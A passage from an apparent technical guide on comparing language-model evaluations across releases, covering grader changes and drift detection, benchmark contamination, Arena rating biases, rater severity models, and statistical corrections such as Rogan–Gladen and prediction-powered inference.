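For the invented grader, a gold bridge means that the old version marks release 4 as well. If the old version accepts 69.3% of the answers, the new version is 6.7 points more lenient on both releases, and one correction is enough. If the old version accepts 74%, it shows a rise of 4 points where the new version shows a fall of 0.7, and the developer should report both results. An AI developer can build a gold bridge afterwards from stored answers, provided both grader versions still run, whereas school testers must plan one in advance because they can't go back and test last year's pupils.

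### Finding changes that nobody announced

A bridging run is only useful if the evaluator knows that the instrument changed, and a company that hosts a grader can replace it without telling anyone. Li deals with this case. A grader marks a product's answers continuously, and an alarm goes off when the marks fall. The fall could mean worse answers or a harsher grader. The method separates the two as follows, with the settings from Li's main experiments:

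1. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside 200 answers with human marks. These anchors and their marks stay fixed.
2. The grader marks all the anchors, and the evaluator records the average gap between its marks and the human ones.
3. From then on, the current grader re-marks one randomly chosen anchor for every five new answers. A decline in the product can't affect these old answers, so only a change in the grader can move the average gap.
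4. The main alarm watches for falling marks on new answers. The anchor alarm watches for the gap to move in either direction.
5. If only the main alarm goes off, the product got worse. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within 300 answers after the main alarm, the verdict is that the grader changed.

The wait in step 5 matters because a harsher grader can set off the main alarm before it has marked enough anchors. If the evaluator concludes that the grader changed, the marks behind the main alarm are unreliable. The product may have changed too, so the evaluator has to mark the new answers again with a grader that works.

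The remaining problem is false alarms. When nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising one if it is run once, but the chance grows if an evaluator repeats the test after every new mark. Li ran the customary rolling test on simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

Li's replacement works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each re-marked anchor multiplies the total by

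1 + λ(q₀ − g)

Here g is the grader's mark minus the human mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q₀ is the average of g at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. This version is a bet that the grader became stricter, and a second version, with the sign reversed, is a bet that it became more lenient. If the grader has not changed, g averages q₀, the multiplier averages 1, and no way of choosing λ increases the total on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone checks it. With two bets on each of five marking criteria, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10%, and the observed rate in Li's experiments was 2 in 60.

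If a stricter grader lowers g from 0.50 to 0.45 on average, a bet of λ = 1 multiplies the total by about 1.05 per anchor. Ignoring random variation, the total reaches 100 after 95 anchors. By then the product has given 475 new answers, so the method suits steady monitoring better than emergencies.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient model, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader of assistant answers, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. On summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 runs and missed the change in the other 10. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the marks in the main stream too. The method still reached the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. In the other 10, it attributed the drop to the product, which had in fact got worse in 7 of them.

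These results depend on marking enough anchors. In a test with an artificial drop in marks, 50 anchors and one re-marking per 20 answers, the main alarm usually went off first, and the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs even though the product had not changed. The human marks also have to remain a valid standard, so evaluators need to refresh the anchors occasionally.

### Test questions that leak

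Anchors for a grader can't reveal that a test question has leaked, because the marking hasn't changed. The leak changes how the question relates to ability, but only for models trained after it. Researchers in educational testing call such changes item drift. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because pupils had heard about acid rain in the news and not because they knew more science.

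OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but no longer reports scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty marking. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose difficult problems for the audit. But the audit found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the solutions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

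OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to look for leaks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months (from 74.9%). OpenAI showed that the models had seen some of the material but did not measure how many points each model gained from it. Its findings therefore don't prove that the rise came from memory, and correcting the trend would require that measurement.

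A more direct test is to give both releases newly written questions of the same type. If release 4's advantage appears only on the old questions, a leak is the likely explanation. The invented suite used the same 1,000 questions for both releases, so a leak could explain its 3-point gain. An evaluator can also drop questions that became easier relative to the rest. Jewsbury and colleagues discard the 10% of their anchors that moved furthest, and repeat this up to four more times. This screening works when a few questions have leaked, but if most have, they all become easier together and the result looks like a gain in ability.

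### Should evaluators freeze an old grader?

The simplest way to avoid this splicing is never to change the instrument. Kolen describes how NAEP split after the anomaly into a main assessment that follows changes in teaching and a long-term assessment that keeps the same booklets and procedures.

Freezing the assessment preserved the trend but also the test's faults, including samples too small to track minority pupils precisely and content that teachers had come to emphasise less. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) adds that a test can miss real progress if it isn't updated as its field changes.

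Keeping an old grader can also distort the trend. In Zhang and Yang's study, the average score gap between sound and deliberately flawed proposals grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations with the new version of Qwen, and from 1.00 to 3.92 with the new Gemma, so anyone who had kept the old versions would have had worse graders. If a grader is equally lenient with every release, the leniency cancels out of the trend, but the effect of missing certain errors may not. If release 4 makes subtler mistakes than release 3, an old grader may miss more of them and give release 4 a higher score as a result.

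Freezing the grader is not always possible either. Claude Sonnet 4's provider restricted access to the model partway through Sunkavalli's study, before the model could mark the English essays. Graders with downloadable weights avoid that risk.

Ho recommends changing a test gradually, so that results stay comparable within any window of four to eight years, and giving up on exact comparability with the first year. The consumer price index works in a similar way. Statisticians replaced rotary phones with mobile phones in the basket of goods and kept measuring inflation. But every replacement requires linking the old results to the new ones, and the errors from these links build up.

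Evaluators of language models can often do better by storing the answers and re-marking the whole series whenever they adopt a new grader. At the prices given earlier, re-marking 4,000 answers costs at most about $20. Re-marking will change scores already published, so each score needs its grader version printed beside it.

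## What do human ratings measure, and how are raters put on one scale?

Human raters have instrument effects of their own. Some mark harshly, many prefer long answers, and different people may judge the next release. Evaluators can save an old grader program and rerun it, but they can't do that with a panel of people. Yet they often treat human judgments as the truth and check other instruments against them. The raters' 2-point drop in the invented example needs the same scrutiny as the automated grader's 6-point rise.

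Human raters usually either vote between two answers or mark answers against a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark.

### How votes become ratings

The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. A model's plain share of wins would depend on how strong its opponents were. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R:

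P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If model A is rated 100 points above model B, it should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, of the votes between them. At 400 points ahead, it should win 91%. A program finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. Two models that were never compared directly can still be compared through shared opponents, if one rating per model is enough to describe its strength on all kinds of prompts.

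The formula depends only on differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction. A rating therefore describes a model's position relative to its current opponents.

### What moves a rating when the model stays the same

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran an experiment in October that shows how opponents affect a model's rating. Ten AI agents each trained the same unfinished NVIDIA model into a chat assistant, and people voted between the results. The agents then had three more days to improve their models before a second round of voting. NVIDIA's own finished assistant, NVIDIA Instruct, was in both rounds unchanged, yet its rating fell from 1,094 to 1,054. The fall may be partly due to chance, since the 95% interval for the first rating ran from 990 to 1,200. But the researchers had also fixed the average of all eleven models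 at 1,000, so NVIDIA Instruct's rating fell as most of the others gained on it. They therefore measured progress by each model's gap to NVIDIA Instruct, which narrowed for eight of the ten.

Prompts also change over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, analysed two million Arena votes. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, which favours models good at those languages. A model that has left the site keeps a rating based on the older mix of prompts. Arena's rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes once two newer models from the same series had joined, so it was most likely to retire older releases. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the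 final ranking.

Arena's voters are not a representative sample of the public. Singh and colleagues believe software developers are overrepresented among them. One sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. If the site attracts different voters next year, its ratings will reflect different tastes.

Developers can also test several unpublished versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two ratings' confidence intervals overlap and that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity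 allows.

LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is within the noise, but a developer who publishes the highest of several noisy scores biases the published rating upward. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so on average the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points above their true rating, and the best of 27 about 22 points above it. The excess shrinks as the published version collects new votes. Until then, a developer that tested one version of release 3 and 27 of release 4 could show a rise even if the model had not improved.

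Sometimes the rated model isn't the one people can use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena now says in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that it lists only generally available models.

A developer can also train a model to suit the voters. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of Arena prompts with an automated grader, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The training did change the model, but mostly in its skill at one kind of test.

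### Controlling for length and formatting

Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added these features to the Bradley–Terry model, a method they call style control:

log-odds that A beats B = (ln 10/400)(R_A − R_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z's describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each z is the difference divided by the sum, so lengths of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The γ's are the effects of these style differences on votes, and the program estimates them together with the ratings. The resulting ratings predict votes between answers of equal length and formatting. When Arena first applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most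 leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Style control can change which model leads. In the second round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA Instruct was 93 points ahead of the model trained by GPT-6 Astra without style control and 7 points behind with it. Users did prefer NVIDIA Instruct. In an extra round between the leading models, it won 39 of its 65 contests with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. The rating without style control is the right one for finding out which assistant people like, while the controlled rating is better, though imperfect, for judging content.

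A longer answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case the control removes real quality along with padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling it would take randomised trials. The control also does not adjust for any style not on its list. Arena's researchers later added emotional tone, which *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) describes as stronger in recent models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting site that also adjusts for loading time.

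The size of the correction can change between releases. In RSI Arena, the estimated effect of length was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, although the intervals overlap. An evaluator can recalculate both rounds with the same style effects to see how much of a trend comes from the correction.

### Do votes and benchmarks agree?

Huang and colleagues also ran 20 benchmarks on their models. For each model, they calculated how much of the gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA Instruct it had closed on each of 12 benchmarks, and used the median as its benchmark progress. In the first round, the rank correlation between this progress and the human ratings was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. WildBench, in which a language model grades chat answers, had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.95.

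Scores on competition mathematics barely tracked the votes, with correlations of 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT. The model with the highest AIME score ranked eighth of ten in the voting. It had learned to reason at great length, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning reached the word limit, so the site had to force a final answer. Voters generally preferred the longer answer, which won 72% of decisive votes.

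With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The two mathematics tests have only 30 and 33 questions, so noise in their scores would weaken any correlation.

Human ratings and benchmarks can rank models fairly similarly and still differ on which ones improved, so comparing changes is more useful for tracking releases. From the first round to the second, changes in benchmark progress and in human ratings had a correlation of −0.19, indistinguishable from zero. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points in human ratings and 4 on benchmarks, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points in human ratings but lost 18 on benchmarks, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring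 programs read.

### Harsh and lenient raters

A mark on a rubric depends on the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre published in 1989, puts all three on one scale:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − s − t_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. θ is the answer's quality, δ the criterion's difficulty, s the rater's severity, and t_k the extra difficulty of the step up to mark k. If raters only accept or reject, there is a single step, and the left side is the log-odds of acceptance.

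Here is a separate small example, in which a lenient rater marks most of release A's answers and a strict one marks most of release B's:

| Rater | Release A accepted | Release B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Strict | 10 of 20 (50%) | 46 of 80 (57.5%) |
| Both together | 70 of 100 (70%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

The combined acceptance rate falls by 8 points even though each rater accepted a larger share of release B. On release A, the lenient rater's odds of accepting are 3 to 1 and the strict rater's are 1 to 1, so their severity differs by ln 3, or about 1.1, in log-odds. After adjusting for severity, the estimated log-odds of acceptance are 0.30 higher for release B than for release A, with a standard error of 0.39. The fall in the combined rate is therefore misleading, but 200 ratings are too few to establish that release B is better.

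The correction works only because both raters marked both releases. If the lenient rater had seen only A and the strict one only B, we couldn't tell from the scores whether B was worse or its rater was harsher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, therefore recommend having several raters mark each answer, with enough overlap to connect all the raters.

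Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries by 17 AI systems, human writers and a rule that copied each article's first three sentences. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above T5 and the human writers, apparently because harsh raters had scored many of those two systems' summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They could not estimate a joint model, so they fitted the model separately for each system. Separate fits don't automatically share a scale, so the new ranking is tentative.

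A simpler design is to have every rater score every submission. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' creative proposals, used this design with four raters. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but these differences cancelled out when the researchers compared teams, because the same raters had scored every team.

In the main invented example, if the same people rated both releases in the same proportions, the drop in their ratings stays at 2 points. Even this design assumes that each person's severity is constant, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that raters may change during an assessment or react to what they have just read. The developer can check this assumption by mixing unlabelled answers from release 3 into the batch for release 4.

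### Language models on a human scale

The Rasch model can also show how automated graders differ from people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated where nine language models fell on that scale.

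All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. They applied the general label "hate speech" more often than their overall severity would predict, but were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models significantly less likely to flag anything. A single correction for severity would not remove these other differences.

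Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models flagged text as hateful less readily (correlation of 0.52), so upgrading the grader could make hateful content appear to decline. These results come from one subject and mostly English text. *Judging the Judges*, a study of school essays, found that a language model graded about as severely as the human expert.

### When raters disagree

Agreement between raters is a measure of reliability, and people are often less reliable than their use as a standard suggests. On the news summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found a weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the criterion. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It can understate reliability when nearly everyone gives the top mark, as many did here, because raters would then often agree by chance. Measured agreement can also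 be low because some raters are harsher than others. In *Too Late to Prune*, a standard agreement coefficient was close to zero, yet the raters' scores for teams correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.55.

Agreement between raters has a practical ceiling on expert tasks. Suppose each question has a right answer and two experts each find it 82% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They will agree on only 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of questions. That is close to the 71% for the GDPval experts, so competent experts can produce such a figure, but one expert's verdict is a noisy standard. High agreement can also mislead. Sachdeva and Boudol's language models agreed closely on whether comments called for violence, even though the steps of the answer scale were out of order for them.

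The choice of human raters also affects how good an automated grader looks. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 language models with three experts and five crowd workers on 1,600 summaries. The rank correlation between the models' and the people's estimates of quality was 0.37. Keeping only the larger models raised it to 0.41, and then dropping the crowd workers raised it to 0.69. An evaluator who replaced crowd workers with experts between releases could mistake the higher correlation for an improvement in the grader.

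More training or a stricter rubric can reduce disagreement that comes from carelessness or unclear instructions. But raters also disagree because they value different things. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a method that groups raters of racist text by similar perspectives and gives each group its own severity scale, instead of reducing everyone's ratings to one consensus label.

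Averaging can completely hide a disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose half the raters want blunt medical advice, half want caution, and release 4 is blunter than release 3. The first group's acceptance rises from 48% to 60%, and the second's falls from 72% to 60%. The average is 60% for both releases, even though each group's acceptance changed by 12 points. A Rasch correction would not solve this, because it assumes a rater is equally severe on every answer, and here the two groups disagree about which answers are better.

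Reporting groups separately leaves each group with fewer ratings and a wider interval, and an evaluator who searches through enough groupings will find one whose ratings appear to have changed. Asking the same people to rate some answers again helps separate differences in values from noise. A rater who reverses the verdict a week later was probably unsure, while a difference that persists across a whole group is more likely to be a real preference. But on a tax question with one correct answer, a persistent difference may mean that one group is wrong.

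## How are automated grades corrected against human judgments?

Grading both releases with the new version of the automated grader removed the effect of the version change, but that version still passes some bad answers and fails some good ones. If people label a sample of the answers, the evaluator can measure how often the grader makes each mistake and use those rates to estimate the true pass rate. The corrections below assume the human labels are correct, although raters make mistakes too.

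### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of truly unacceptable answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of acceptable answers, the grader's pass rate p is made up of answers it accepts rightly and answers it accepts wrongly:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

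θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model graders. Statisticians call the correction's denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

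An imperfect grader flattens a trend by multiplying changes in the true rate by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, J is 0.6, so a true rise from 50% to 90% appears as a rise from 60% to 84%. This grader overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above 75%.

In the invented example, people label a random 500 answers from each release, and the developer compares their labels with the verdicts of the grader version that originally marked that release:

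| | Release 3, old version | Release 4, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 70% | 76% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Corrected rate | 0.40/0.60 = 66.7% | 0.36/0.55 = 65.5% |

The raw 6-point rise becomes a fall of 1.2 points. The corrected rates have a larger standard error than the raw ones, because the developer has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity:

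SE² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that people found unacceptable and acceptable. For release 3, n is 4,000, m₀ is 167 and m₁ is 333, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The standard error for release 4 is 3.0 points, so the change of −1.2 points has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval from −9.5 to +7.0. Grading more answers would barely narrow this interval, because about 83% of the variance comes from the 500 labels. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each of the grader's two rates, which makes the intervals more accurate.

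Cochran's Q for the three instruments falls from 4.3 to 1.7 (p ≈ 0.42). The grader's estimate no longer conflicts with those from the suite or the raters, but mostly because its error bar is now so wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator measures how far the grader's pass rate is from the human one on the labelled sample, and subtracts that gap from its pass rate on everything:

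θ = p − (grader's pass rate on the labelled answers − human pass rate on the same answers)

Among the 500 labelled answers from release 3, the grader wrongly accepts 10.0% and wrongly rejects 6.7%. Its pass rate is therefore 3.3 points too high, and the corrected rate is 70 − 3.3 = 66.7%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the same, but its standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 2.0 for this method.

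A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust for an unusual sample:

θ = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (p − grader's pass rate on the labelled answers)

If the labelled answers happen to be better than the rest, the grader will tend to pass more of them than of the full set, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance, which gives about 0.6 for both releases. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it ignores the grader.

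With the same data, the methods give these standard errors for the change between releases:

| Method | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.2 points |
| Human labels alone, 500 per release | 3.0 points |
| PPI | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ | 2.4 points |

The developer would estimate θ better from the 500 human labels alone than with the Rogan–Gladen correction. That correction takes only the grader's error rates from the labelled sample and ignores how many of the answers people accepted, which is direct evidence about θ. PPI++ uses both, which makes its estimate about as precise as one from 750 human labels alone. Even unlimited automated grading would raise that number only to about 800.

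Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that the best-tuned PPI++ is more precise still. They also tried the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for only 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models). On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The ordinary formula would give an interval about 0.25 wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone. The graders had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so they added little or nothing to the human labels.

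These comparisons assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the graded ones. Evaluators often build labelled sets for another purpose, such as studying a grader's mistakes, and these sets contain a different share of bad answers. Lee and colleagues simulated this with a grader of sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. If half of the graded answers are acceptable but three quarters of the labelled ones are, PPI overestimates the acceptable share by 10 percentage points. Rogan–Gladen stays correct as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

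Lee and colleagues also worked out when Rogan–Gladen is better than using the same human labels for a purely human evaluation. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and automated grading is free, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) must exceed about 0.71 even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

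### When the grader is barely better than chance

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. At J = 0.2, the pass rate moves by only 1 point when the true rate moves by 5, and the correction has to multiply every error by five to undo this. The table shows the standard errors, in points, for one release with a true rate of two thirds, 4,000 graded answers and 500 random labels:

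| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With a poor grader, PPI++ sets λ close to 0 and relies almost entirely on the human labels. Ordinary PPI keeps λ at 1, which makes its estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula can give impossible results, such as a negative estimate of the true rate when a grader with a specificity of 0.70 passes only 25% of answers. With few labels, the estimate of J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), the formula's denominator, can also be near or below zero by chance.

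### Can one calibration serve several releases?

Labelling 500 answers for every release is expensive, so developers are tempted to measure the grader's errors once and reuse them. Suppose the new version of the grader marks both releases and errs equally on both. The specificity in the numerator cancels, leaving

change in θ = (p₄ − p₃) / J = (76 − 76.67) / 0.55 = −1.2 points

The standard error falls from 4.2 points to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. Uncertainty about J adds almost nothing to this, because its contribution is proportional to the raw change, which is tiny. The 95% interval runs from −4.6 to +2.2.

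Reusing one PPI correction for both releases doesn't correct the change between them, because subtracting the same amount from each score leaves the raw change as it was. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ with labels borrowed from another model is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes it equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler tested the assumption of equal errors on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the right answer. The graders saw the reasoning without the final answer letter. Fiedler measured each grader's errors on Qwen's answers and used them to correct the scores of both models.

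In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the corrected results put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, so its errors depended heavily on which model it was grading.

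An evaluator who measured J in biology would have seen a warning sign in Gemma 3's low value, 0.09 with Mistral Large. The sign was much weaker in mathematics, where J was moderate for both models and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The true gap in mathematics was 0.3 points in Gemma 3's favour, but the shared correction gave −8.9 points with one grader and −5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

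In mathematics, PPI++ with separate labels for each model estimated the gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen to within about a point. In biology, it got the sign right but estimated gaps of about 14 points, roughly three times the true one. Successive releases from one developer are probably more alike than these two models, which come from different companies, but a new release can still change its style or the kind of mistakes it makes.

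Here is what happens when mistakes become harder to spot. Suppose 65% of answers are truly acceptable in each of three releases and the grader's sensitivity stays at 0.95, but its specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.50:

| | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Raw pass rate | 75.8% | 77.5% | 79.3% |
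| Corrected with the first release's calibration | 65.0% | 68.2% | 71.4% |

The grader creates a false rise of 3.5 points, and the outdated correction increases it to 6.4. With 4,000 answers per release and 500 labels from the first release, the false rise would be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, so it would look like real progress.

In the main example, the developer has labels for checking the grader's new version only on release 4. If that version's specificity were 0.65 on release 3, release 3's corrected rate would be 69.4%, and the change would be −4.0 points instead of −1.2. Correcting release 3 with either version's calibration gives 66.7%, which is some evidence that the new version's calibration holds on that release. But the estimate from the old version's calibration has a standard error of 2.9 points, so 69.4% can't be ruled out.

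Testing the assumption of equal errors directly takes many labels, because only about a third of the answers are unacceptable and only those can be used to measure specificity. With 500 labels from each release, the difference in specificity would have a standard error of about 5 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take more than 4,000 labels per release. This developer would do better to label a random 500 answers from each release and use PPI++, which does not assume equal errors. The result is −1.2 points with a standard error of 2.4.

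### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified grades AI-written bug fixes with automated tests, which can pass code that an open-source project's maintainers, the developers who decide what enters it, would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The fixes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

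The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without being told who or what had written each one. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The test pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate.

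METR also converted the results into the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

The evidence on the trend is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The difference was 15.5 points (standard error 4.6) without the adjustment for human fixes, and 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when released. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores, though that result is noisy too. METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because it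 comes from only 47 fixes.

If the gap did widen, the likely reason is that specificity fell. METR counted every fix that failed the tests as unacceptable, which assumes a sensitivity of 1. The unadjusted gap is then (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity), which should shrink as models improve unless specificity falls. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate θ barely rose, but many fixes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Specificity fell because the tests caught a smaller share of the fixes that maintainers would reject.

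The assumption about failed fixes is roughly right. In a side check, METR found that the tests rejected valid fixes for 1 of 27 issues, although OpenAI found many such cases among the harder problems it audited.

A rejection for poor code quality counts as a grader error if the grade is meant to measure whether a project could use the code as it stands, but not if it is meant to measure whether the code fixes the bug. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a rejected fix.

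The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fitted lines to METR's five acceptance rates, leaving out one at a time and predicting it from the rest. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with a squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But with five noisy points, a flat line can easily predict better even if the true rate is rising. The data are too few to establish a rise or rule one out.

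### Assuming only limits on the grader's errors

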